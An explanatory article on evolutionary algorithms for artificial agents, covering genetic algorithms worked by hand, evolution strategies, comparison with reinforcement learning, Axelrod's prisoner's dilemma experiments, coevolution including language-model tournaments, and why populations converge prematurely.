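# Evolving the behaviour and the values of artificial agents

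## How evolutionary algorithms change what an agent does

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method inspired by natural selection. A computer keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and makes new candidates by copying and altering those that scored well. Engineers use such algorithms to lay out circuits and draw up timetables. Researchers also apply them to agents, which are programs or robots that observe their surroundings and act in them. The agents' behaviour improves over the generations, so that a robot gets nearer to an exit or a game-playing program wins more games.

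Offspring inherit a genome, which is a description of the agent that a computer can copy with changes. It may be a string of bits, the connection weights of a neural network, a program or a few sentences of English. An agent's score is called its fitness and determines how many offspring it gets. Usually the genome specifies behaviour fairly directly. In a smaller body of work, it contains something that affects behaviour indirectly, such as a rule for what counts as a reward, and the agent learns its behaviour from those rewards during its life. Selection acts on what agents do in both cases, so it is easy to overlook how different their genomes are.

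### One generation by hand

The simplest version is a genetic algorithm (GA) on strings of 0s and 1s, which Mitchell (1995) describes in *Genetic Algorithms*. The GA generates a random population of strings and scores each one. It then picks two parents, with better strings more likely to be chosen, and with some probability swaps their tail ends (crossover). It occasionally flips a bit in the two offspring (mutation). It keeps producing offspring this way until there are as many as in the original population, then replaces the old strings with the new ones (replacement) and scores them. A run typically lasts 50 to 500 generations, sometimes more.

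A string of bits can encode behaviour. In Mitchell's example, a robot has at most 100 moves to get from an entrance to an exit. Two bits encode each move (10 for forward, 01 for left and so on), so 200 bits describe the whole trip, and the score depends on how close the robot ends up to the exit.

A smaller problem fits on paper. Say the task is to find the whole number from 0 to 31 with the largest square. The answer is obviously 31, or 11111 in binary, but the algorithm has only the scores of the strings it tries. A classroom page, *A Genetic Algorithm By Hand*, starts from four strings that came out of coin tosses:

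| String | Number | Score (its square) | Share of total | Expected copies | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 14.4% | 0.58 | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 49.2% | 1.97 | 2 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 5.5% | 0.22 | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 30.9% | 1.23 | 1 |

The scores add up to 1,170, an average of 292.5. To choose parents, picture a roulette wheel on which each string takes up a slice in proportion to its score, and spin it four times. This is fitness-proportional selection. If *f*ᵢ is the score of string *i* in a population of *n*, then on each spin

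P(*i*) = *f*ᵢ / (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

Multiplying that by *n* gives the expected number of copies, which is the string's score divided by the average score. Whitley (1994), in *A genetic algorithm tutorial*, calls this ratio "fitness" and the raw score the "evaluation". Most writers don't clearly distinguish the two, but only fitness depends on the rest of the population. The string 11000 always scores 576, but its expected number of copies would be only 0.64 in a population with an average score of 900.

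The four spins selected 11000 twice, 01101 and 10011 once each, and 01000 not at all. Crossing 01101 with 11000 after the fourth bit produces 01100 and 11001. Crossing the second copy of 11000 with 10011 after the second bit produces 11011 and 10000. In decimal, the four offspring are 12, 25, 27 and 16, with scores of 144, 625, 729 and 256. The average score has risen from 292.5 to 438.5, and the best score from 576 to 729.

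Mutation comes next. Mitchell gives 0.001 per bit as an example of a mutation rate, which for the twenty bits in the whole population means one flip in about fifty generations. If the flip happens now, in the middle bit of 11011, the string becomes 11111 and the search ends.

Selection could also have lost the middle 1 that 11111 needs. At the start, only 01101 had a 1 in third place, and with 14.4% of the wheel, it had a 54% chance of not being copied in four spins. If it had dropped out, crossover could not have produced 11111, because crossover only rearranges bits that some parent already has. Real populations are much larger than four, but they can also lose useful variety before they reach a good solution. This is called premature convergence.

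### How hard to select, how much to mutate

Roulette-wheel selection was long the most popular method. Its weakness, as Eiben and Schoenauer explain in *Evolutionary Computing*, is that a single exceptional individual can take over the population very quickly. If the individual 11000 had scored 57,600 instead of 576, it would have filled 99% of the wheel.

Tournament selection, now the more common choice, avoids this problem. The algorithm draws *T* individuals at random and makes the best of them a parent, so only their ranking matters. If *T* = 2 and the same string can be drawn more than once, 11000 wins 44% of tournaments among the four strings above, whether it scored 576 or 57,600. If *T* = 3, it wins 58%. Changing *T* is therefore a convenient way to adjust selection pressure, which is how strongly reproduction favours the best scorers.

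Neither method guarantees that the best individual survives. The roulette wheel has about a one in fifteen chance of never selecting 11000. In the run above, 11000 got two copies, but crossover broke up both, and the string is absent from the next generation. This did no harm because two of the offspring were better, but losing the best individual might do harm on a harder problem. Many designers therefore add elitism, which copies the best individual, or the best few, into the next generation unchanged. Others let parents and offspring compete for the same places, which also guarantees that the best score never falls.

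Whitley puts the usual mutation rate below 1% per bit. Too much mutation turns the search into a random walk, while too little fails to restore bit values the population has lost. Eiben and Schoenauer describe the design problem as balancing selection, which reduces diversity, against variation, which increases it, and they concede that there is not much theory to guide this. Most people find their settings by trial and error, sometimes with dozens of runs for each combination. Chance affects the outcome so much that Eiben and Schoenauer call the results of any single run meaningless.

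### Genetic algorithms, evolution strategies and genetic programming

Several people had the idea independently. Alan Turing wrote of a "genetic or evolutionary search" in 1948, and Bremermann had run computer experiments on optimisation by evolution by 1962, according to the history in *Intelligent Computing* (2022). During the 1960s, John Holland developed genetic algorithms at the University of Michigan, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel invented evolution strategies in Germany, and a third group, around Lawrence Fogel in the United States, evolved simple state machines. The three groups worked separately for about fifteen years. John Koza added genetic programming in the early 1990s, at about the time people began to treat these approaches as one field.

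Holland wanted both to understand adaptation in nature and to borrow it. According to *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025), natural selection appealed to him partly because the designer doesn't have to specify in advance every feature of a problem and every action it calls for. The classic genetic algorithm has a genome of discrete symbols, usually bits, and relies mainly on crossover to combine good pieces from different parents, with mutation playing a minor role.

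In an evolution strategy (ES), the genome is a list of real numbers, such as the settings of a machine or the weights of a network. Each new candidate is made by adding a little random noise, drawn from a bell curve, to all the numbers at once. The early versions used no crossover, and their selection left less to chance, since only a fixed number of the best candidates went through. Many recent versions no longer breed separate individuals in the usual way, but keep one list of numbers, try out many noisy copies of it, and move the original towards the copies that scored well. Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Basics*, a chapter of their textbook on evolving neural networks, that this kind of update has the advantage of also using the bad copies, which carry information about which way not to go.

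Genetic programming evolves programs. Koza stored each program as a tree, with operations at the branching points and inputs or constants at the tips. A tree might encode the rule "if there is food ahead, step forward, otherwise turn left". Crossover swaps branches between two trees, and mutation alters a branch, so programs can grow or shrink over the generations, unlike fixed-length strings of bits.

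Researchers long disagreed about crossover. The GA school thought it essential, while some who worked without it claimed that it did harm. Eiben and Schoenauer report a compromise: crossover helps when swapping parts between two solutions makes sense for the problem, and otherwise mutation alone may be enough.

### Evolution and reinforcement learning

The main alternative to evolutionary algorithms for producing behaviour from a score is reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent receives numerical rewards as it acts and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Both approaches look for a good policy, the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into what it does. They differ in how they credit individual actions for a reward. If a robot makes forty moves and gets a reward only at the end, the reward alone doesn't show which moves earned it.

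One large branch of RL answers by keeping a running forecast of future reward for every situation and correcting it after each step. If the forecast is 5 in one situation and 2 in the next, with no reward in between, then the 5 was probably too high. The correction is

V(*s*) ← V(*s*) + α [*r* + V(*s*′) − V(*s*)]

where *s* is the situation, *s*′ the one after it, *r* the reward on the way and α a small learning rate. With α at 0.1 the forecast drops from 5 to 4.7. Over many repetitions the final reward works its way back along the chain until each move has its own share of credit or blame.

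An evolutionary algorithm runs the agent from start to finish and gives it one total score, without any of this bookkeeping. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette, 2011), a survey that first appeared in 1999, describes credit for single decisions as implicit. A bad decision becomes rarer because the policies that contain it leave fewer offspring.

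Evolutionary algorithms waste a lot of information because they score the whole policy only at the end of a run. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms*, a section of their AI textbook, give the example of an agent that goes left in a place where going left is a mistake. An RL agent can learn that immediately, while evolution may remove the mistake some generations later. The number of possible policies is also enormous. With six situations and four possible actions there are 4,096 policies, and with 250 situations, which is still a very small game, there are about 10¹⁵⁰. Scoring them can take a long time too. Whitley calculates that if one evaluation takes an hour, 10,000 of them take more than a year, which is enough for 50 generations of a population of 200.

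One reason to throw the detail away is that it can mislead. Moriarty and colleagues built a tiny world with two places that look the same, both blue. Going left from the first gives a reward of 3, and going left from the second gives a penalty. Q-learning, a standard RL method, keeps a single entry for "blue, left", which averages −0.5 across the two places. "Blue, right" averages 1, so the agent always goes right and gets 1.0. An agent that also can't tell the two places apart can average 1.875 by avoiding the second one and going left whenever it sees blue. A population of 50 policies consistently converged on that solution, with about 80% of its members carrying it, because policies that led into the second blue place scored worse. This is a toy case, and Moriarty and colleagues grant that a Q-learner with some memory of where it has been could distinguish the two places, but robots and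 game players rarely see the full state of their world either.

Long delays between an action and its effect are the other main reason. Policy-gradient methods, a second branch of RL, vary single actions at random and strengthen those followed by high reward. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) shows that the noise in the resulting gradient estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps in an episode. An ES varies the parameters only at the start of an episode, so longer episodes add no such noise. RL methods can shorten the effective horizon, for instance by giving distant rewards less weight, but this biases the estimate when actions have lasting effects.

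Evolution has a weakness of its own with rare events. An RL agent that stores its forecasts in a table keeps what it learned about a situation even if years pass before the next visit. A gene for a situation that hardly ever comes up has almost no effect on fitness, so mutations accumulate in it, and a population can forget a correct response that it once had. (RL agents that use a neural network in place of a table can forget as well.)

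RL is still the dominant method of training language models from a score. But in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an ES to adjust every parameter of multi-billion-parameter models, and it beat established RL implementations on several measures, including tolerance of delayed rewards. Some goals are also better scored as a whole than in parts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses an ES because its target is a relation between two separate outputs, a model's answer to a question and its report about its own knowledge, which can be judged only by comparing the two.

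### What the genome can hold: one forager, three designs

In a hypothetical experiment, a simulated animal spends 1,000 steps in a field of berries. Eating a red berry gives it two units of energy, and eating a blue one takes away three. Its fitness is the energy it has at the end, which the experimenter uses to decide how many offspring it gets.

In the first design, the genome holds a policy. Each gene pairs a situation with an action, such as turning left when a red berry is on the left or turning away when a blue berry is ahead. The forager follows this policy throughout its life without learning.

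The second genome holds a learner's starting point, for example the initial weights of a network, how fast they change, and how often the forager tries something at random. The experimenter fixes the reward, say the change in energy at each step, and the forager uses RL to improve on what it was born with. Learning within a life is now the inner loop, and selection across lives is the outer loop. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) describes a similar experiment, in which Eriksson and colleagues evolved the learning rate and the degree of randomness for agents that had to capture food. A designer must also decide whether offspring start with what their parents learned (Lamarckian inheritance) or have to learn everything again (Darwinian inheritance).

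The third genome holds the reward function itself, the rule that produces the signal the forager learns to maximise. It might consist of three weights:

reward = *w*₁ × (red berries eaten) + *w*₂ × (blue berries eaten) + *w*₃ × (new ground entered)

The animal has to find for itself a policy that brings in reward, and selection then favours the weights that led to good policies. Elfwing and colleagues did something similar with the same food-capture tasks, using a GA to set the weights of extra rewards added to the task's own. A written principle can play a similar role. A forager controlled by a language model might inherit the sentence "avoid any berry that has made another animal ill", and the model would have to work out what that requires at a particular bush.

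The third forager keeps four things apart that are easy to run together. Fitness is the energy total, which the animal need never observe. Reward is the signal that arrives at each step. The policy is what the animal ends up doing. Its values are what its learning treats as worth having, here red berries and perhaps new ground, and the three weights represent them. (RL has a technical term, "value function", for the forecast V above. That is an estimate of how much reward is on the way, and it says nothing about what ought to count as reward.)

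A reward can differ from fitness and still help to increase it. New ground contains no energy, but a forager rewarded for reaching it may find more berries than one rewarded only for eating, so selection can favour a positive *w*₃.

The three designs behave differently when the field changes. If a fence blocks the usual route to the red berries, the first forager walks into it unless a gene happens to cover fences. The third looks for a way round because it still finds red berries rewarding. If the blue berries become nourishing, the second forager, whose reward is energy, can discover this within its life as long as it sometimes tries one. The third has a negative *w*₂, so it keeps avoiding them, and does so more reliably the better it learns. Only selection on *w*₂ over later generations can correct that.

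Selection also requires differences that affect fitness. In a field without blue berries, *w*₂ has no effect on energy, so mutations will accumulate in it, just as they do in a gene that matters only in a rare situation. Some foragers in such a population could have a strong aversion to blue berries and others a strong taste for them, yet all could behave the same way and have the same fitness until the first blue berry appeared.

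## Evolving strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. When the same players meet many times, each can respond to what the other did before, so defecting now may lead to a lower score later.

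Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and played them all against each other. Tit for tat, a simple program submitted by Anatol Rapoport, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won the first tournament against 13 other entries. Axelrod circulated the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, which tit for tat also won. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) then tested whether a genetic algorithm could evolve strategies that did as well, starting from random ones.

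### Seventy genes

A round has four possible outcomes for each player: R if both cooperate (3 points), T if only this player defects (5), S if only the other one does (0), and P if both defect (1). Axelrod's players remembered the last three rounds, so there were 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, from RRR to PPP. For each history, the genome had one gene, either C (cooperate) or D (defect), that set the player's next move.

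The first round has no history, so six more genes encoded both players' moves in three imaginary earlier rounds. If those rounds were RRR, the player opened with the move in its RRR gene. If it then cooperated and the other player defected, its next move came from its RRS gene.

This genome can encode tit for tat, with a C for the 32 histories ending in R or T, where the other player has just cooperated, and a D for the other 32. There are 2⁷⁰ possible genomes, or about 10²¹. A computer testing a hundred of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4%. Researchers still use such tables. *Evolving Personalities in Chaos* (2026), for example, has a version with 18 genes that covers two rounds of history.

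Like the first of the three foragers, these players inherit a policy and learn nothing during their lives. Points determine which players breed, but no gene refers to points.

Axelrod used only eight of the 62 tournament entries as opponents, because a program's scores against those eight accounted for 98% of the variation in tournament results. Each of the 20 players in a generation played a 151-move game against each of the eight, about 24,000 moves in all. A player with an average score got one mating, a player one standard deviation above average got two, and a player one standard deviation below got none.

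Each mating produced two offspring, with an average of one crossover and half a mutation per genome. Axelrod did 40 runs of 50 generations each, testing at most 1,000 genomes per run.

### Eleven runs out of forty

Most runs produced something very like tit for tat. The median player scored about as well, and the evolved players made the same choice as tit for tat would have made 95% of the time. Five genes came out the same way in the vast majority of players:

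| Last three rounds | Next move | Axelrod's description |
|---|---|---|
| RRR | C | "Don't rock the boat" |
| RRS | D | "Be provocable" |
| TSR | C | "Accept an apology" |
| SRR | C | "Forget" |
| PPP | D | "Accept a rut" |

In 11 of the 40 runs, however, the median player did substantially better than tit for tat, which averaged 428 points a game against the same eight opponents. Axelrod's threshold for this was 450 points. Mutual cooperation throughout a game earns 453, so a player that loses points to any opponent can hardly reach 450 unless it exploits another.

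The players in these 11 runs defected in the first round, and sometimes in the second, and their later moves depended on how the opponent reacted. One of the eight opponents turned out to be exploitable, and they kept exploiting it. With most of the others they had a sequence of moves that restored cooperation, although they cooperated somewhat less with two of them than tit for tat did. No program in the tournament had managed to do both. Their early defections also broke what had looked like the main rule for success, which was never to defect first.

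Such players were rare because an opening defection is expensive for a player that can't yet make use of the reply. Once a population had settled into reciprocity, a mutant that defected first would usually score worse and disappear before the other necessary genes could evolve. Axelrod had not expected evolution to do much better than tit for tat, and only the repeated runs revealed that it could. (Small populations also lose variety quickly, which makes it harder to leave such a dead end.)

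Repeated runs also showed that some genes had spread without being better than the alternatives. The six genes that set the players' imaginary starting history soon became nearly uniform within each population, but they differed between populations. The choice of history mattered little as long as the other genes could adapt to it. Genes for histories that rarely came up could also spread because a successful ancestor happened to carry them.

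Axelrod then did 40 runs without crossover, in which each child had a single parent. Only 5 of them produced the more effective players, compared with 11 before. Axelrod reports this difference as significant at the 5% level on a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 9%, so the result only modestly supports crossover.

Axelrod declined to call the new players better than tit for tat. They did better against eight particular opponents in fixed proportions, but were probably not very robust in other environments. Even among those eight, their advantage depended on exploiting one opponent whose share stayed fixed. If the opponents had also reproduced according to their scores, this exploitation would have made that opponent rarer, and the new players would have lost their advantage.

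### Training against more opponents

An obvious response is to train against more opponents. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used more than 170. (The "reinforcement learning" of the title refers to an evolutionary algorithm and particle swarm optimisation, another population-based search method.) One design was again a table of 64 genes, but its entries depended on the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two and the player's own last two. They evolved populations of 40 for 500 generations and kept the best ten players in each generation.

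Harper and colleagues ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times. The trained players took the top 11 places, with the evolved table first, and tit for tat never won. The best players never defected first, unlike those from Axelrod's 11 exceptional runs. This is probably because the larger collection includes several strategies that retaliate harshly, so a defection that raises a player's score against one opponent may lower it against many others.

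These players were still specialized, though to a broader set of conditions. When Harper and colleagues flipped 5% of all moves at random, the evolved table dropped out of the top 15. A strategy that people had designed to cope with noise came first, followed by two players evolved under noise. Rankings also depended on how success was scored. A player that always defects won about 162 of its 175 matches, as many as any other strategy, but was not among the top 15 by points because its matches earned both sides little.

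Tit for tat's reputation depended partly on its opponents. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original Fortran programs working again and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the repetitions. But the entrants knew it had won the first tournament, and many had written programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, tit for tat fell out of the top 16, and the evolved table from 2017 came first again. The result is encouraging, although the table had probably trained against many of the same strategies.

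### When the opponents evolve too

In Axelrod's second experiment, each player met the other 19 members of its own population instead of the eight fixed opponents. The ten runs showed a common pattern. Cooperation fell at first, because few of the random strategies responded much to what the other player did, and defecting always scores better against an unresponsive player. As defection spread, everyone's score fell. After about 10 or 20 generations the trend reversed, and players that reciprocated cooperation took over.

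Two reciprocators in a population of 20 are enough to start the recovery. Over 151 moves, two players that always defect get 151 points each. Against a defector, tit for tat gets 150 points and the defector gets 155, so a lone tit-for-tat player among 19 defectors is slightly behind. But two tit-for-tat players get 453 points each when they play each other, which raises their average to about 166, while the 18 defectors average about 151.

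In coevolution, an agent's fitness depends on other evolving agents. This removes the fixed target that Axelrod had warned about, but it makes scores harder to interpret. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) notes that the best fitness of a coevolving agent is relative to the adversaries it met. With the same genes, tit for tat gets 150 points a game among defectors and 453 among other tit-for-tat players.

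Since 2025 several groups have run tournaments of this kind with language models. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, mixed models from Google and OpenAI with ten classic strategies in a population of 24. After each round of matches, they updated the number of copies *N* of each strategy by the rule

*N*′ = *N* × (*F* / *F̄*)²

where *F* is the strategy's average score per move and *F̄* the average over all the strategies. They then rounded the results and adjusted them to keep the total at 24. A strategy that scored 20% above average would thus grow by 44% before rounding.

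When a match had a 10% chance of ending after each move, models from both Google and OpenAI survived. With a 75% chance, most matches ended after a single move, so models had little opportunity to retaliate. Under these conditions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated only 2% of the time and grew from 2 copies to 16. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time and died out. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so chance may have affected the details. Selection changed the number of copies of each model but did not alter the models themselves, so Gemini's behaviour came from its training and the prompt.

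*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) had models write whole strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, then turned the strategies into code. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated this with four newer models and three styles of prompt. Each population started with four players of each attitude, and higher scorers reproduced more until one attitude had taken over. The cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. The aggressive attitude took over in 2% to 27% of runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Flipping 10% of moves at random made aggressive takeovers more common in all 12 combinations.

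No new strategies appeared during the evolution in either of these studies. Vallinder and Hughes had allowed new strategies to emerge in a 2024 study, using a game where players choose how much to give to others. The better-performing half of each generation survived and advised newcomers, which then wrote their own strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those based on GPT-4o.

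Selection may not be the cause, however. If a model tends to make a strategy a little more generous when rewriting it, the population will become more generous even if survivors are picked at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they could not rule this out, so *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a comparison without selection. Random bit flips don't favour generosity, so this problem is new to experiments in which language models mutate the strategies.

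Results from two-player games may not carry over to large groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) studied three games in which agents imitated successful peers. Large groups ended up mostly selfish and poor in all three, while groups of four preserved some cooperation in two. One plausible explanation is that a player in a pair can retaliate against the defector directly, whereas a player who stops contributing to a large group punishes everyone.

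### Cycling, forgetting and collusion

Reciprocity can disappear from a coevolving population even after it has spread. When everyone cooperates, tit for tat and a player that always cooperates both get 453 points a game, so selection favours neither. Mutations can then accumulate in the genes for retaliation, as they did in the forager's unused weight for blue berries, and the population gradually loses its ability to deal with defectors.

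A defector that appears at this point gets 755 points from every player that always cooperates. Its descendants spread, cooperation collapses, and reciprocators may have to evolve again. The population can repeat this cycle indefinitely, with each generation well adapted to the previous one but without making lasting progress.

The third failure, collusion, appeared in experiments with Tron, a computer game based on the 1982 film. Two motorcycles move at constant speed and leave walls behind them, and the first to hit a wall loses. In *The Internet as a Virtual Ecology*, Funes, Sklar and colleagues (1997) report that they first evolved small neural networks by letting them play each other. The networks often ended up driving in tight spirals, as far from the opponent as possible. Funes explains in *Initial Experiment*, a section of a thesis on the work, that such players avoid confrontation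 and split the point awarded for a tie.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this kind of mutual restraint would count as a success. But Funes and colleagues wanted programs that could play against people, and two players moving in spirals don't learn how to do that. The fitness function rewarded results within the population, where a tie was good enough.

To remedy this, they put the game on the internet, where 100 programs played human visitors. On another computer, 1,000 new programs evolved against a test set of 25, which included the 15 most successful against people. These 15 did not breed with the new programs, so the two sides could not evolve a truce. The best ten new programs then replaced the ten worst on the website.

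After 22,494 games, the programs' share of wins had risen from about 28% to 35%. This understates their progress because the visitors were also learning. The programs won 67% of visitors' first games but only 44% of their tenth. Among visitors who played at least ten games, the programs' win rate over each visitor's first ten games rose from around 40% to nearly 64%.

### Keeping old opponents

Outsiders are not always available, and an easier remedy is to keep earlier champions as opponents. A player that can no longer counter an old strategy then loses points immediately. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used this method for a three-against-three game of capture the flag between simulated boats. A language model rewrote programs of 500 to 1,700 lines, and the highest-scoring programs became parents.

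Trained against a fixed set of opponents, the stronger of two existing systems produced programs that won 78% of games against those opponents but only 34% against new ones. Li and colleagues' system added each new champion to the set of opponents, and its programs won about 74% of games against opponents from training and 62% against new ones.

The old champions may not fully explain the new system's success. The system also gave extra weight to whichever opponent was hardest to beat, retested promising programs over 20 games per opponent, and used more computation than its rivals. The retesting was important because scores from three games had almost no correlation with scores from longer tests.

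The effect of past opponents is easier to see in *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), which varied how many of them a program had to face. The game was Core War, in which small programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to make each other crash. A warrior can, for example, litter the memory with instructions that stop any program that runs them. The survivors share points at every time step, so a warrior scores more by lasting longer and by eliminating the others. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and mutated the warriors.

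Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, these specialists could beat or tie 96% of the human-written warriors, but the average specialist managed this against only 28%. This supports Axelrod's suspicion that players evolved against a fixed environment would do badly elsewhere.

They then ran evolution in rounds. In each round, a new warrior evolved to beat earlier champions, which did not change. Over 96 runs, the warriors beat or tied a growing share of 317 human warriors they had not trained against. This happened even when each new warrior faced only the latest champion, so a changing opponent was enough to make the warriors more general.

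Training against more past champions reduced cycling. Kumar and colleagues counted cycles of three champions in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and found 77% fewer when warriors trained against ten rounds of champions than when they trained against one. However, each new champion makes up a smaller part of a growing field, so the pressure to find something new declines.

The warriors from separate runs also came to perform more alike against human opponents, although the trend was weak and showed up only across many runs. Their source code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to selection acting on a program's behaviour rather than its code. Two warriors with quite different code could have nearly the same record, yet they might respond differently to an opponent neither had met.

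## Why populations stop improving too early

Within a few generations, copies of one mediocre agent can fill a whole population. The run may continue for thousands more generations, but the scores barely improve. Variety disappears because selection multiplies the relatives of whichever member currently scores best, and because luck affects which members leave offspring even when they all score the same.

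### How fast the best member takes over

Suppose one member of a population is better than all the others and offspring are exact copies of their parents. The takeover time is the number of generations until its copies fill the population. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, work it out for tournament selection. Let *Q* be the share of the population that does not consist of copies of the best member. A tournament between *s* members has an inferior winner only if all *s* of them are inferior, which happens with probability *Q*ˢ. So *Q* becomes *Q*ˢ after one generation, and that number is again raised to the power *s* in the next. With *n* members, *Q* starts at 1 − 1/*n*, and the takeover is practically complete when it reaches 1/*n*. This takes about

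*t* = (ln *n* + ln ln *n*) / ln *s*

generations. For 20 members and tournaments of two, the result is 5.9. Tournaments of four halve it.

Under roulette-wheel selection, the time depends on how the scores are spread. If they are spaced evenly between zero and the best, Goldberg and Deb's approximation gives *n* ln *n* − 1 generations for a population of *n*, or about 59 generations for 20 members. A single exceptional score makes the time much shorter.

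Real runs don't end on this schedule, because crossover and mutation keep producing new members. Goldberg and Deb treat the takeover time as a rough guide to how long a run can go on before mutation becomes the main source of anything new. The early winner is only the best of a random set, and its bad genes spread along with its good ones. If 11000 had taken over the four strings in the hand-worked example, every string would have ended in three 0s, although a 1 is better in all three places. Genes with a small effect on the score are most at risk, since differences elsewhere in the genome hide their contribution until the better version has been lost.

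### What chance removes

Now suppose that all members score the same, so selection has nothing to work on. Each offspring copies a parent drawn at random from the *N* members. Two offspring have the same parent with probability 1/*N*, and then they carry the same version of every gene. Otherwise they differ as often as two members of the previous generation did. If *H* is the probability that two members differ at a given gene, its value in the next generation is therefore

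*H*′ = (1 − 1/*N*) *H*

Biologists call this loss genetic drift. A population of 20 loses 5% of its remaining variety each generation, so only about 8% is left after 50 generations. Axelrod's populations were this size and ran for this long, though mutation restored some variety.

| Population | Takeover time, tournaments of two | Neutral variety left after 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.9 generations | 8% |
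| 50 | 7.6 | 36% |
| 200 | 10.0 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 12.8 | 95% |

A larger population therefore protects well against drift but poorly against takeover. It also requires more evaluations, one for each additional member.

Useful genes can also disappear by chance while they are rare. In a population of 20 with tournaments of two, the best member has about a 13% chance of leaving no copy, because it may never be drawn for a tournament.

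Part of this noise comes from the way the computer draws parents. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, compare the usual roulette wheel, which can give a member anything from zero to *N* copies, with a version that spins once and reads off *N* evenly spaced pointers. The second method gives each member its expected number of copies, rounded up or down. The string 11000, with 1.97 expected copies, would have received one or two and could not have vanished at this step. Gulayeva and colleagues also point out that weaker selection, the obvious remedy for takeover, gives drift more influence over the outcome, and the population can still converge on a poor solution.

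### Why crossover and mutation don't simply repair the loss

As the hand-worked example showed, crossover can't restore a gene that the whole population has lost. It also has less effect as a population becomes more uniform, since swapping the tails of two identical strings changes nothing. *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) draws on an analysis of populations without selection, in which crossover had no influence on their final diversity and diversity could vanish much faster than it came back. Each improvement sets off another partial takeover, so frequent improvements can leave a population no time to recover its diversity.

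Diversity may have time to develop during long pauses in improvement. *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that genetic algorithms evolve near-maximal diversity on Jump, a standard test function in which the population stays on a plateau of equal scores before it can reach the optimum.

Mutation can bring back a lost gene, but a higher mutation rate also damages more good genomes. In a genome of 200 bits, a rate of 0.001 per bit leaves 82% of copies unchanged, while a rate of 0.01 leaves only 13%. Tournaments of two can at most double the best member's copies in each generation, which doesn't make up for changing 87% of them. Unless most mutations are harmless or the algorithm saves an unchanged copy of the best member, the population will lose its best solution about as fast as it finds it.

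A low mutation rate, by contrast, can make the population wait too long for improvements that need several bits to flip together. At a rate of 0.001 per bit, one particular bit flips about once in 1,000 offspring, which is tolerable, but three particular bits flip together only about once in a billion. Goldberg and Deb note that the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of genes that must change at once.

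### Guarantees that take forever

A genetic algorithm with mutation will eventually find the best solution but may not keep it. The computer scientist Günter Rudolph showed this in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (1994) for the classic algorithm, which uses crossover, mutation and roulette-wheel selection but no elitism. Mutation can turn any string into any other, so every possible population has some chance of following any other. In the long run, each population has a fixed probability above zero, including those without the best string. The probability that the best string is present therefore never approaches 1, and the algorithm finds and loses it infinitely often.

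If the program stores the best string found so far, the probability that the stored string is the optimum does approach 1, even if that string never breeds again. Neither result depends on the starting conditions or the type of crossover.

The second theorem has little practical value, as Rudolph grants. Checking every string in a finite set is also certain to find the best one, but it may take longer than anyone can wait. A program that draws strings at random and remembers the best one has the same guarantee. A designer needs to know the chance of success within the available time, which the theorem does not provide.

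Some popular algorithms are not guaranteed to find the highest peak, however long they run. Many evolution strategies adjust the size of their own mutations. Under a classic rule, mutations get larger if more than a fifth of recent ones were improvements, and smaller otherwise. This helps the search home in on a nearby peak. But Rudolph (2001), in *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence*, proved that an elitist strategy with a rule of this kind can stay on an inferior peak forever.

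The proof adds up the chances that each mutation reaches a better region across a gap. Suppose the first mutation has a 10% chance, and each failure shrinks the steps enough to halve that chance, to 5%, 2.5% and so on. Over infinitely many attempts, these chances add up to 20%, so the strategy has at least an 80% chance of never getting across. Rudolph shows that the actual sum is finite both for bell-curve mutations and for a distribution that produces far more large jumps.

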